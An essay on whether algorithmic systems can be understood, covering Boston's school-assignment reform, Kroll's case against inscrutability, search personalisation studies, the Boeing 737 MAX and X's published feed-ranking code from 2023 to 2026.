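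Sandvig and colleagues give a similar warning at the end of their article. They ask readers to imagine that the Viola-Jones detector becomes the accepted way to find faces. Programmers would then stop thinking of it as one option among several. They would build it into a larger program, which other programmers would build into a product, perhaps in hardware that is expensive to change. Any ethical flaw in the detector would end up in the product, and even the product's engineers might not know they were using the detector.

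The warning also counts against their claim that published algorithms are open to criticism. In their scenario, the critic can read the paper but doesn't know which products rely on it, and the engineer who has the product has no reason to read the paper.

Good documentation can fix this. OpenMV's *Viola Jones Face Detector*, a page for people who program a small camera, names the 2004 paper and the database of faces used in training. It says the detector generalises "to all faces", then warns that faces with features not found in the database can confuse the detector. These claims contradict each other, but a programmer who reads the page at least knows what to test.

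### An example with three schools

Critics of the webcam had to guess which method it used, but Boston's school district had published its method for assigning students to schools. In *School Choice*, Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez (2003) took the rule from a page on the district's website and the record of a federal court case.

Each family ranked the schools it wanted. Each school gave first priority to children who lived within walking distance and had a sibling there, then to other children with a sibling there, then to other children within walking distance, then to everyone else. A lottery broke ties. In the first round, each school considered only the children who had ranked it first, and gave them seats in order of priority until it ran out of seats or children. These assignments were final. In the second round, schools with seats left did the same for the unassigned children who had ranked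 them second, and so on. This rule is also known as immediate acceptance.

Suppose there are three schools, A, B and C, with one seat each. Students 1 and 2 both prefer A to B and B to C. Student 3 prefers B, then A, then C. School A's priority order is 1, 2, 3, and B's is 2, 3, 1. (C's order turns out not to matter.)

If all three rank the schools truthfully, students 1 and 2 apply to A in the first round, and student 1 gets the seat. Student 3 is the only one who ranked B first, so he gets B. In the second round, student 2 applies to B. She has the highest priority there, but student 3 already has the seat, so she ends up at C, the school she wanted least.

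Now suppose student 2 lies and lists B first. Student 1 still gets A. Students 2 and 3 both apply to B in the first round, and student 2 gets the seat because of her priority. Her lie has moved her from C to B and student 3, who told the truth, from B to C.

Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez proposed two replacements. One was deferred acceptance, an algorithm that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, in which schools fill their seats only tentatively. If all three students tell the truth, A holds its seat for student 1 and rejects student 2, while B holds its seat for student 3. Student 2 then applies to B. She has higher priority there than student 3, so she takes his seat without having lied. He applies to A, which rejects him because student 1 has higher priority, and he then goes to C.

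The instructions for each algorithm are about a paragraph long, and the crucial difference is the word "tentatively". A parent with no training could find it, though she might need an example like this one to see why it matters.

One example proves that Boston's rule can reward a lie, but proving that deferred acceptance never does requires considering every possible set of students, schools and lists. Part of the reason it never does is that, with one seat per school, each seat ends up with the highest-priority student who ever applied for it. A student therefore loses nothing by asking for another school first, so student 2 has no reason to lie. Ruling out every more elaborate lie takes a longer proof, which Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez credit to Lester Dubins and David Freedman (1981) and to Alvin Roth (1982). Economists call a rule that never rewards lying "strategy-proof".

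Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez themselves proved it for their other proposal, top trading cycles. In this algorithm, each student points to her favourite school, and each school points to the student with the highest priority there. If you keep moving from each student or school to the one it points to, you eventually return to one you have already passed, so there is always at least one loop. Every student in a loop gets a seat at the school she points to and leaves the process. The remaining students then point again, ignoring full schools.

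Suppose an honest student gets her seat in the fourth step. Any school she liked better filled up in the first three, through loops that didn't include her. She can't stop those loops from forming by pointing to a different school, so those seats will go to the same students whatever list she submits. Lying therefore can't get her a seat she likes better than the one she gets by being honest.

### How Boston changed its rule

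A *Boston Globe* reporter read the 2003 article and wrote about it. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues recount in *The Boston Public School Match* that two members of the district's staff then invited them to a meeting in October 2003. Some of the staff doubted that parents misstated their preferences. The economists asked which elementary school was the most popular, and the staff named the Lyndon. When the economists asked whether every nearby family ranked it first, the staff said of course not, because you can't get into the Lyndon without priority.

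Boston's school district gave Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues its records and asked them to prove their case against its school assignment rule. They published the results in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (2006). They couldn't know which school any family truly wanted, so they looked for a mistake they could identify from families' ranked lists alone. If more children rank a school first than it has seats, it fills up in the first round. A family that ranks it second can't get in, and has wasted its second choice. This follows from the text of the rule and can be shown without data.

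Many families evidently knew not to rank an oversubscribed school second. In 2001–02 the Lyndon had 50 seats, and 151 families ranked it first but only 45 ranked it second. A volunteer group of parents in the west of the city had been advising its members to put a "safe" school second. But many other families made the mistake. The Timilty, a middle school open to the whole city, had 263 seats and 618 families who ranked it first, and another 536 wasted their second choice on it. Of the 15,135 students in the study, 2,910 had ranked two oversubscribed schools first and second, and 782 of those got none of the schools on their lists. At least 63 of the 782 would have got one if they had deleted their second choice. The rule probably hurt many more families, since this is only one of the possible mistakes.

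One had to read the rule to see the problem. Depending on the age group, between 77% and 86% of students got the school they had listed first. But the district's own guide told parents who wanted a better chance of their "first choice" to "consider choosing less popular schools", so many had probably listed first a school that they thought they could get. The percentages were high partly because of the problem, and someone who studied only the results might have concluded that the system was working well.

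But publishing the rule had not been enough to make it fair. Publication had helped parents who understood the rule, or knew someone who did, and disadvantaged parents like those of student 3. Superintendent Thomas Payzant told the School Committee in May 2005 that a strategy-proof algorithm "levels the playing field" by reducing the harm to parents who don't strategise or do it badly. At a public hearing in June, a father of four described having to tell other parents "don't make your first choice your first choice".

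The committee's members were not economists, and the district's staff had prepared a presentation called "Algorithm 101" for them. Boston Public Schools' *Recommendation to Implement A New BPS Assignment Algorithm* (2005) repeats much of that presentation. In the report's example, an imaginary girl called Estella most wants to go to the Murphy school but has priority at the Channing, where she has a sibling. A boy called Frank has priority at the Murphy and most wants the Channing, so the top trading cycles algorithm would let them swap.

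Deferred acceptance might not give Estella and Frank the seats they want most. Suppose each school has one seat, and a third child also wants the Channing most and has a priority there between Estella's and Frank's. In a case like this, which Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez take from Roth, deferred acceptance can send Estella to the Channing and Frank to the Murphy, though each would prefer the other's seat. A swap would make both of them happier, and the third child would go to a third school either way. But it would put Frank into the Channing ahead of the third child, who has higher priority there.

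No theorem shows whether it is worse to lose efficiency or to violate priorities. A task force of community members had preferred top trading cycles. Payzant argued that a priority, such as the one for having a sibling at a school, belongs to one child at one school and that families should not trade it away. In July 2005 the School Committee voted for deferred acceptance. Because the two algorithms were written down, people without technical training could see that they were choosing between efficiency and respect for priorities, and could argue about the choice.

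Even here, the published rule did not fully describe what the district did. When Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues ran the old rule on the district's data, they failed to reproduce 1,066 of the 15,135 assignments, or about 7%. Staff had assigned some students by hand, defined siblings inconsistently, and followed some unwritten policies. The records also listed 36 students as having received an oversubscribed second choice, which was impossible under the rule as described. The criticism of the old rule still holds, because its flaw was in the text. But a parent who understood the rule perfectly could still have been wrong about why her daughter had missed a place.

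The reform also did not change which schools a child could apply to. In 2014 Boston replaced its three large zones with a list of schools for each home address, based on distance, capacity and test scores. A study that the district commissioned found in 2018 that this system had worsened segregation and kept Black and Hispanic students out of top schools, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *Report asserts that assignment system fails city's minority students*. Parents could now safely rank schools honestly, but that was little help if the good schools were not on their list. In 2024 Parag Pathak, one of the economists behind the reform, co-wrote an op-ed that urged the city to re-examine the assignment system and questioned the cost of transporting students across the city (quoted in *School choice, school quality, and student performance*, 2024).

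### How much of the software in use is published

Boston is close to an ideal case for Sandvig and colleagues. The rule was short and didn't learn from data, a public body had posted it, and a few economists had the skill and patience to study it. Many other school districts would have been harder to examine because, as Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues note, districts often don't publish their precise rules. Even in Boston, after the flaw was published, it took a newspaper story and two years of meetings to bring about a vote.

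Sandvig and colleagues' concession about unknowable systems doesn't weaken their argument, since one good example is enough to refute the assumption that nobody can scrutinise any algorithm. But when they say that "many" algorithms are in textbooks, they are counting algorithms, and they don't estimate how many of the systems in use consist of them. Their main case study is a surveillance system they made up from published parts, and they could say only that HP had "probably" used the kind of method they described.

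## The case that every system can be understood by its purpose and its results

Critics of HP's webcam never saw its program, but Consumer Reports could still test whose faces it followed and in what light. A regulator could also have asked HP which people it had tested the camera on before selling it. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll thinks these two kinds of inquiry are enough to understand a system. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because people always build a system for a purpose, and others can examine both that purpose and what the system does.

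Kroll therefore disagrees with Weizenbaum, who thought that no one could understand large systems any longer. But he also has less faith in reading code than Sandvig and colleagues do. He writes that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a system.

### By design and by results

Kroll takes his two ways of understanding a system from formal logic. Logicians can define a collection by a rule, such as "the even numbers between 1 and 9", or by listing its members, 2, 4, 6 and 8. They call the first kind of definition intensional and the second extensional. Kroll says one can likewise understand a system through its design or through a record of what it does.

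Someone who takes the design route asks what the system is for, who decided that, which alternatives they rejected and why, and how they know that the finished system meets its requirements. She looks for the answers in design documents, review minutes and software tests. A test is a small program that runs another program on a chosen input and checks the output. For example, a test might put a post from a blocked account into a feed and report a failure if the post appears. Programmers often consider tests their most up-to-date documentation.

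Kroll takes aviation as a model. Aircraft engineers begin with invariants, properties that must always hold. For example, when a pilot moves a control, the matching surface on the wing or tail must respond. The engineers might attach several motors to the surface, so that the others can move it if one fails. Anyone who knows the invariant can see why the plane has more motors than it seems to need, without knowing how a motor works. Makers of safety-critical software also write an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended. Burrell had named complexity as a source of opacity. Kroll replies that aircraft are complex too, and their makers still give robust guarantees of safety.

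His other main example is a lender that trains a model on its past borrowers. The model might well learn that people in good clothes repay their loans more often, since people with higher incomes tend to dress better. The correlation could be strong, but good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and an applicant can borrow a suit. Kroll says the lender should reject such a model when checking whether it suits its purpose. A reviewer can object to the model knowing only what it is for and that it relies on clothing. She might have to discover that reliance by experiment, for instance by submitting photographs of the same applicant in different clothes.

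Judging a system by its results means looking at its inputs, its outputs and what happens in the world afterwards (its outcomes). Kroll imagines a lender whose scores underrate a minority group. Raising the score of everyone in the group would make the outputs look fairer. But if the model is bad at predicting which members of the group can repay, the extra loans may go to people who can't. The group would then have more defaults, which a reviewer who looked only at the scores would miss.

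### Opacity as somebody's choice

Kroll argues that it is a category error to call a system inscrutable, because the reasons belong to the people who designed it and put it to use, not to the machinery. Those people must have had grounds for thinking the system good enough, and others can demand to hear them. For example, it is hard to say why an advertising system showed a particular person a particular ad, but the company still spends a great deal on the system because it has measured the clicks and the profits. Kroll says the lack of an explanation for a single ad is "merely a design choice".

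Kroll therefore attributes opacity to power. The operators know how the system performs, or could find out, and the people it affects can't make them tell. He grants that mathematical limits such as Rice's theorem can make some programs impossible to analyse, but says designers can avoid writing such programs. If a company applies an inadequate system to people anyway, he wants to call it malpractice. As in medicine, a critic would have to show that more responsible behaviour would have prevented the bad result. Kroll admits that hardly anyone has worked out what sufficiently responsible behaviour would be for software.

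The word "choice" is too broad here. A company that hides its design documents can release them tomorrow, but one that trained a model carelessly can't simply decide to make it easy to follow, and may have to replace it. Weizenbaum could agree that the Pentagon's programmers were guilty of malpractice and still say that nobody understood what they had built.

### Testing without reading

Kathrin Passig, who traced complaints about incomprehensible software back to the 1960s, reaches a conclusion close to Kroll's. In her Eurozine essay, she compares software testing to buying a used car. The buyer glances under the bonnet, then takes the car for a drive to see whether it brakes, changes gear or makes strange noises. Software engineers call this black-box testing, and they run many such tests, including some for rare events. They use it even on code they can read, because in large, complex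 programs it finds more mistakes in a given time than checking the logic does.

Aircraft have had electronic flight controls since the 1960s, and Passig describes how engineers protect passengers from software errors. They install two, three or four versions of a critical system, written by separate teams and running partly on different hardware. If two of three versions agree, they overrule the third. If each version gives a wrong answer on one flight in 10,000 and their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong on the same flight about once in 33 million flights. But if all three teams worked from the same mistaken specification, all three versions will be wrong together and comparing their answers won't reveal the error.

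Passig notes that makers of machine learning systems hardly use such safeguards yet. She blames this partly on weak incentives. When a plane crashes, everyone can see that the victims suffered from the same fault, but people wrongly refused credit by a program don't know about each other. Passengers can also change airlines, while a prisoner can't choose which software estimates his risk of reoffending.

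Philosophers have made similar arguments about when people may trust a result. *Beyond transparency* (2025) describes one view, that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output only if someone has shown her how the algorithm reached it and she has reason to believe that explanation. The alternative, computational reliabilism, bases her trust on evidence that the algorithm is reliable. *Against Interpretability* (2020) goes further and challenges the widely held view that machine learning has an important "black box problem".

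### People are opaque too

Passig also points out that the alternative to opaque software is often a person, and people don't know all the influences on their own decisions. A bookseller can explain why she recommends a novel, but her explanation may have little to do with what made her think of it. Doctors use general anaesthetics without fully understanding how they work. Passig would like to understand all these things better, but she objects to holding software to a stricter standard than other black boxes.

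This is a good argument against banning software just because it is opaque. But it doesn't show that anyone understands the software, only that a bookseller can be opaque too. A faulty program can also refuse the same kind of applicant at every branch of a bank, while a prejudiced loan officer affects only the people who come to her desk. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) accepts that human decisions are opaque and often biased, but adds that automated decisions at scale create new problems for people who want to contest them.

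The dispute continues over the use of AI in science. Koskinen holds that scientists must take appropriate responsibility for their work if others are to trust it, and that nobody can take such responsibility for the workings of an AI application when these are unknown. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that Koskinen overlooks how similar AI opacity is to human opacity.

### How many Google results are personalised

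Outsiders can sometimes learn things from a system's results that insiders with the code don't know. In autumn 2012, Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues, in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, set out to measure how often Google gives different people different results for the same search. Comparing two users wasn't enough, because results also vary with the time, the data centre, the user's last search and whatever Google is testing. When the researchers searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing shop Urban Outfitters, for example, they got pages about Urban Outfitters in Hawaii. The effect of one search on the next disappeared after ten minutes, so in later experiments they waited eleven minutes between searches.

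For their main measurement, Hannak and colleagues paid 200 people in the United States $2 each to run 80 searches from their own Google accounts. For each search, the researchers' software ran the same query at the same time from two new accounts with almost no history. Any difference between the two new accounts' results was noise. The participants' results differed from those of a new account 11.7 percentage points more often than the new accounts' results differed from each other, and the researchers attributed this gap to personalisation. They called the figure a lower bound because Google had switched off some personalisation for the type of connection the participants used.

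*No one in control* (Hodson, 2015), an article in *New Scientist*, reported that Google's engineers thanked Hannak, and that they had never made such measurements and hadn't known the exact effect of their own personalisation. Hodson mistakenly gives the figure as about 12% of searches, when Hannak's paper counted results. If 100 searches return ten results each and personalisation changes 117 of the 1,000 results, those changes could all be in 12 of the searches or spread over all 100.

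The engineers could not have learned this number by reading the code, because it also depends on who searches, what they search for, and which pages are on the web. They could have measured it more easily than Hannak did, so their ignorance fits Kroll's account of opacity as a choice.

Estimates of how much search engines personalise results vary. Lazer, Mislove and Wilson (2017), in an extended version under the same title, found that Bing personalised 15.8% of results. *You can't see what you can't see* (2019) describes a study of academic searches in which only 53% of results appeared in both personalised and unpersonalised lists. That study got its unpersonalised lists through the privacy tools Startpage and Tor, so its baseline differed from Hannak's. Anyone who quotes such a figure has to say which results the researchers compared.

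### Knowing what happened but not why

Hannak and colleagues also tried to find the causes of personalisation. They created Google accounts that differed in one feature at a time, such as the user's age, gender, browser or past searches, and ran the same 120 searches from each. Only location and whether the user was logged in had a measurable effect. Experiments like this give outsiders some evidence about why results differ. But Hannak and colleagues acknowledged that Google might personalise by a feature they hadn't thought to vary, and that it might change its methods at any time.

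They also found that nine of the 22 computers they rented from an Amazon data centre in Virginia received results meant for people in the United Kingdom. They suspected that a database listed the wrong location for those machines, but they could not determine the cause. A Google engineer with the right logs might have found it quickly.

Results are most informative when the reviewer knows exactly what the system was supposed to do. Hodson mentions a lottery for US green cards that Kroll investigated, in which a faulty program picked winners who had applied at the very start. The lottery was supposed to be random. If a tenth of applicants had applied that early, the chance that even ten random winners would all be among them is one in ten billion. Nobody needs the code to see that something went wrong, though somebody needs it to find the faulty line. The reverse doesn't hold, because results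 that look random don't prove a lottery fair. If an official had slipped in one cousin among thousands of honest winners, the results would look the same. (Kroll has worked on cryptographic ways for an auditor to check such a draw.)

A system's purpose and results can sometimes together explain why it behaves as it does. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that rates how likely arrested people are to be arrested again. ProPublica found that, among people who were not re-arrested, COMPAS had wrongly rated Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Kroll explains the disparity without looking at the code. The designers wanted a given score to mean the same risk for everyone, and the two groups had different re-arrest rates.

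Suppose the software rates 50 of 100 people in one group as high risk, and police re-arrest 30 of them. In another group of 100, it rates 25 as high risk, and police re-arrest 15. A high-risk rating means a 60% chance of re-arrest in both groups. Police also re-arrest 20% of the low-risk people in each group, 10 of 50 in the first and 15 of 75 in the second. But the software gives a high-risk rating to 20 of the 60 people (33%) in the first group who are not re-arrested, and to 10 of the 70 (14%) in the second.

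Regulators could use such patterns to learn about a system's design. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* proposes that when a system's errors fall much more heavily on some groups than on others, the law should presume that its operator must disclose more, unless the operator can justify the pattern. Error rates reveal no trade secrets, so an operator would have little excuse for withholding them.

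Kroll concedes that the mechanism of a learned model is generally hard to follow, and he recommends careful experiments or new data instead. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) asserts that the opacity of these models is intrinsic to their mathematical complexity and not merely a result of secrecy or poor documentation. Kroll could accept this about the mechanism and still insist that the lender justify using the model. But his answer does little for an applicant who wants to know why the lender refused her, since the lender's overall error rates don't explain the decision in her case.

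Kroll distrusts explanations of single decisions, because a system can produce a plausible explanation for a wrong answer too. In an example from Passig, a program identifies a bird in a photograph as a Kentucky warbler and adds that it is yellow with a black cheek patch. The description doesn't show how the program identified the bird, because one system named it and a second system then chose a description to fit the name. The applicant's lender could likewise give her a reason that was chosen to fit the decision after it was made.

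### When the design documents are wrong

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX count against Kroll's argument. The first was in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, two weeks after his article appeared, and the second was in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. Together they killed 346 people. According to Fox Business' *FAA approved Boeing's 737 Max but failed to properly review it*, in both crashes software called MCAS had activated by accident and forced the plane's nose down.

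MCAS had a clear purpose, and Boeing had documented it at length. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by JATR, a team from NASA and ten national and regional aviation authorities, reports that Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. Boeing then modified it for low speeds, and a "relatively benign system" became a much more aggressive one. Fox Business quotes the team's finding that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a "complete and integrated function", and that the documentation was "extensive and fragmented".

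Boeing had also assumed in its hazard assessments that pilots would respond to a fault in a certain way, but the NTSB, which investigates accidents in the United States, found that the pilots in the crashes responded differently. Passig describes systems in duplicate or triplicate, but MCAS relied on a single sensor for the angle at which the wing met the air. The FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, lists this as the first safety issue in its review.

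Kroll could answer that these were failures of engineering and oversight, and that investigators with Boeing's documents and the flight data worked out what went wrong. Minsky would probably have recognised a program that someone had patched for a second job without rethinking the whole. JATR partly supports Minsky, warning that complex systems may interact "in unforeseeable ways" and that a plane can comply with every standard and still be unsafe. Wiener's point also applies, because investigators understood the problem too late to save the passengers.

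The crashes show that a design document records what its writers believed, which may be false, but they don't show that the plane was beyond understanding. Aviation is still a fair example of how well the method can work, with one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over the five years before the review. But it achieves this with regulators who can demand the documents and ground the planes.

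### A company without diagrams

Kroll writes that information about design decisions is "always available", but a few paragraphs later he says that the people who need it for review generally can't get it. This is one reason he also proposes understanding systems by their results. He admits, too, that badly documented development is remarkably common.

Facebook is a good test of both routes. In a lawsuit over its handling of personal data, a court-appointed expert asked two senior engineers in March 2022 what about 55 of the company's subsystems stored about users. According to The Intercept (2022), one of them, Eugene Zarashaw, said no single person could answer that. When the expert said somebody must have a diagram, Zarashaw replied that engineers there rarely made them and that "the code is its own design document often". Results were not much help either. Facebook lets users download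 a file of their data, but the file doesn't show what it leaves out, and Zarashaw said finding the gaps would take more work than making the file.

Weizenbaum's followers could cite this hearing as proof of their view. Kroll would say that Facebook chose not to keep records and could still reconstruct them. Zarashaw partly supported that position when he testified that "a significant team effort" might produce an answer about the 55 subsystems. Meta, Facebook's parent company, told The Intercept it was no surprise that a single engineer didn't know where all the data was. The users who had sued were by then in the fourth year of their case and could not assemble such a team themselves.

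## Whether published code shows what a running system does: the releases by X, 2023 to 2026

Unlike Facebook, X (formerly Twitter) has published much of the code behind its feed. No other large platform has published as much, so X's releases are the best available test of how much outsiders can learn about a running system from its code.

X has released the code for its For You timeline in stages since March 2023, each time leaving out something that affects what users see. The timeline, which users see by default when they open the app, mixes posts from accounts they follow with posts from strangers.

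### What X released, and when

On 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter put part of its ranking code on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. Musk predicted that anyone would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users" (quoted in Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). The code did reveal some things that users cared about. For example, if a post's author had a paid blue checkmark, the code by default multiplied the post's score by 4 for viewers who followed the author and by 2 for those who didn't.

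The release did not include the learned model that scored the posts. In *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, published by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, Solomon Messing wrote that the code was there but "missing specifics", such as key parameters and the data.

Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, complains that X never updated this code, although Musk had promised regular updates. But Bekavac and Mayer count two substantial updates, in July 2023 and September 2025. That is still few, since Musk said on the day of the first release that the company would change the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. At that pace, X would have changed it more than 350 times between the two updates.

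The September 2025 update added 65,319 lines in a single batch. It introduced Grok, a large language model from Musk's company xAI, to label posts, for example as spam or violent. X published neither its instructions to Grok nor the current ranking weights.

In January 2026, Musk promised to publish within a week all the code that determines which posts and ads X recommends, and to do so again every four weeks (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). Ten days later, a new repository (a project's files and their change history) appeared on GitHub. xAI had rewritten the system around Phoenix, a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. Phoenix estimates how likely a given viewer is to like a post, reply to it, report it and so on. In the repository's introductory file, *X For You Feed Algorithm*, xAI wrote that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature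 and most heuristics". The file included the formula that combines Phoenix's estimates into a score, but not the formula's weights.

PPC Land called this the complete source code. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, disagreed. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), he called it a "redacted" version and said that such releases "give you a pretense that they're being transparent". He worried that people might think they could use the code to audit X. Musk had written that the algorithm was "dumb", but that people could at least watch X struggle to improve it, which no other social media company allowed. Musk was right about the other companies, but that doesn't answer Thickstun's question of what anyone could do with the code. The January release shows that a likely reply raises a post's score and a likely report lowers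 it, but not by how much, so a reader can't tell which of two posts would rank first.

X did not keep to its four-week schedule, which called for five releases by May. A copy of the repository from that month records only three batches of changes. The May edition of xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) lists the additions, including code that places ads in the feed, a service called Grox that labels posts, and a small version of Phoenix that anyone could run. According to Glitchwire's *X Open-Sources Its Algorithm Again*, X still withheld the ranking weights, various thresholds and age limits, and some services.

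The rewritten code was easier to follow. Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm* compares the 2023 code to a city that different teams had built in layers over a decade, and describes the new code as one model with "a handful of pipes around it". But understanding the code around the model may not tell a reader much about the model itself. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* objects that in the January release, biases once visible in the source code are now inside the model.

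The largest release, on 13 August 2026, included the working ranking weights and the code that filters out posts. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report on a Russian security news site, called it far more substantial than the earlier ones. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that the repository had grown roughly 10 to 15 times larger. Keith Coleman, X's head of product, told TechCrunch that people would be "fairly shocked" by the release.

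### Walking backwards through 615,000 lines

The most careful study of any of these releases examines the code from September 2025. Few people audit source code. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audit studies in which only one, about news apps, examined source code directly.

X's 2025 repository had about 615,000 lines but did not include the ranking weights or the instructions to Grok. Bekavac and Mayer therefore worked backwards from what users see. They used X's help pages and its staff's public posts to list the components that X described as live or new. Then they traced each component upstream from the code that assembles the finished timeline, to find which program supplied each piece of information. They stopped when they found the source in the repository or reached a reference to something outside it. They used AI models to help trace references through the files,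 and checked every claim against the code themselves.

They also checked reachability, meaning whether the running pipeline still uses a given piece of code. Old code often stays in a repository after nothing uses it.

They sorted the components that passed this check into four tiers. A component is *fully inspectable* if the release contains both its logic and its numbers. Their example is the formula that converts an account's raw reputation score to a scale from 0 to 100. The raw score rises with the number and standing of the account's followers. The program takes the natural logarithm of the raw score, multiplies it by 5.21, adds 130 and rounds the result. A raw score of 0.00001 becomes 70, before the program applies a penalty to accounts that follow far more people than follow them.

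A component is *parameter-dependent* if readers can see its logic but X sets its numbers elsewhere. For instance, the code multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, unless X's servers supply a different number. A component is *interface only* if readers can see the code that requests a result from another program, but not how that program produces the result. Grok's labels are an example. A component is *opaque* if the release contains little more than its name. For example, the software can also recommend posts from an internal table of "evergreen" posts that X keeps, but the code doesn't show how a post gets into the table.

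To show how the tiers combine, Bekavac and Mayer traced an imaginary post, a reply by a user with a blue checkmark, to a viewer who doesn't follow him. A program called tweet-mixer fetches the reply from one of about 35 sources of strangers' posts. Settings outside the release determine which sources are on. The software drops the reply if it is more than 48 hours old or the viewer has already seen it, and anyone can inspect these rules in full.

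Other programs then attach information to the reply, including the author's checkmark, an estimate of how well the reply matches the viewer's interests and, if X has switched them on, Grok's labels. All of this information comes from services that X didn't release. Next, an unreleased model called Navi estimates the probability of 15 reactions, such as a like. The code multiplies these probabilities by ranking weights and adds them up. The real weights were on X's servers, and the published value of every one was 0.0, so the released code would have given every post a score of zero.

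The code then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 56.25% of the score. X could have changed these numbers too. Up to four filters remove the reply if Grok has labelled it as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Readers can see how the filters work, but not why Grok chose the labels. If the reply passes, the software places it in the timeline among ads, suggested accounts and a video carousel, whose code was missing entirely.

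A reader of the 2025 code could therefore diagram the reply's route fairly accurately, but couldn't tell whether the reply would reach the viewer.

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where running code relies on something outside the release, which they call *dead-ends*. Two were the ranking models, Navi and an early Phoenix that was switched off by default. One concerned the services behind the interest-matching scores, and another concerned the settings and data behind the reputation scores. Three concerned Grok: how it produced its labels, what the labels meant, and which topics its category numbers stood for. Three more were the unpublished sources of the evergreen table, of an index of evergreen videos, and of the checkmarks other than blue. The last three were the missing video product, the values of 30 ranking weights, and the switches that turned whole components on or off.

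Without the reachability check, they would have reported many more. The 2025 update left three pipelines from 2023 in the repository, although the new timeline didn't use them. The old files referred to 36 parameters that the release no longer defined. These included 17 ranking weights, a rule that favoured authors with checkmarks, and filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. A critic who found these filters could easily have accused X of suppressing its competitors with code that, as far as the release shows, no longer ran.

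Bekavac and Mayer compared releases of the code and found that the multipliers of 4 and 2 for authors with checkmarks had disappeared by 2025. But the software still passed the checkmark to the ranking model, which might have learned to favour or penalise it. Nobody outside the company could measure that effect from the code.

Grok could also label a post as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label "does not affect the recommendations". Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts the comment, since no filter or score used the label. They also found code that could record how many posts of each kind a user had seen, but they couldn't tell whether X had turned it on or what X did with any records.

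They acknowledge that all this describes the released code, not the live system. They did not analyse the rewritten repository of January 2026, because they had started before it appeared and X's help pages still referred to the old one. When they published in November 2026, the code they had audited was at least ten months out of date. Their method still applies to the new code, but their list of 13 dead-ends can't be assumed to.

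### How X scores a post

The new system, like the old one, scores a post by adding up weighted probabilities. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned guide to the August code, gives the weights as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report.

Suppose a user follows two people. One posts about a football scandal and the other posts about the weather. Phoenix estimates a 10% chance that she will like the football post and a 1% chance that she will reply to it, and each of these adds 0.05 to the post's score. But it also estimates a 1-in-2,000 chance that she will report the post, which subtracts 0.117 and brings the total to −0.017. The estimates for the weather post are only 4% for a like and 0.2% for a reply, but the chance of a report is just 1 in 100,000, so the post scores about 0.028 and ranks higher.

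If the chance of a report on the football post were 1 in 4,000, that post would score about 0.04 and rank first. The order therefore depends on Phoenix's estimate of a very small risk, and even someone who knows every ranking weight can't work out that estimate without the live model.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula uses the chance that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes and reports the post has received. Reports have a huge weight partly because they are so rare. After the August release, people divided 234 by 0.5, the weights for a report and a like, and wrongly claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. The repository now includes a long comment correcting this mistake. Antipov's headline, which translates as "copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like", is correct about the weights but invites the same misreading.

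The 2023 weights caused a different confusion. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. If the post's author then engaged with the reply, the weight was 75, and a report had a weight of about −369, according to Hello AI. In CSMaP's article, Messing wrote that a reply was worth 27 reposts and a reply with a response from the author 75 reposts. The second figure is right, but a reply was worth 27 likes, or 13.5 reposts. The raw weights are a better starting point for comparing the years, although even these mean little by themselves, since doubling all of them would double every sum and leave the posts in the same order.

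Users can sometimes make use of published weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* pointed out that negative feedback counted heavily in 2023, so people could improve their feeds by taking a little time to mark posts as uninteresting. It also warned that platforms change their weights often. X had already updated the published file once by the time the article appeared.

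The August code adjusts the sum to get the final score. It moves posts with negative totals into a tiny band just above zero, where they keep their order but rank below everything else. If several posts by one author are competing, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, down to a minimum of 25%. Four posts that each scored 0.07 would end up with 0.07, 0.044, 0.031 and 0.024, so the weather post would overtake the fourth. The software also multiplies by 0.75 the scores of strangers' posts and of replies and reposts from people the user follows. It can lift one post by a little-known author to around fifteenth place to see how people react. When two people follow each other, the reply weight for their original posts rises from 5 to 20.

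People at X chose all of these rules. In January, xAI had written that the model "does all the heavy lifting". A reader who took this literally would have underestimated how much of the ranking was ordinary code that she could criticise.

### What the August release answered

Bekavac and Mayer concluded that the 2025 code did not show which behaviour X rewards, how Grok's labels affect what gets removed, or how much a checkmark counts. The August release shows which behaviour X rewards, if the published weights are the real ones. Its configuration files also include many of the missing switches.

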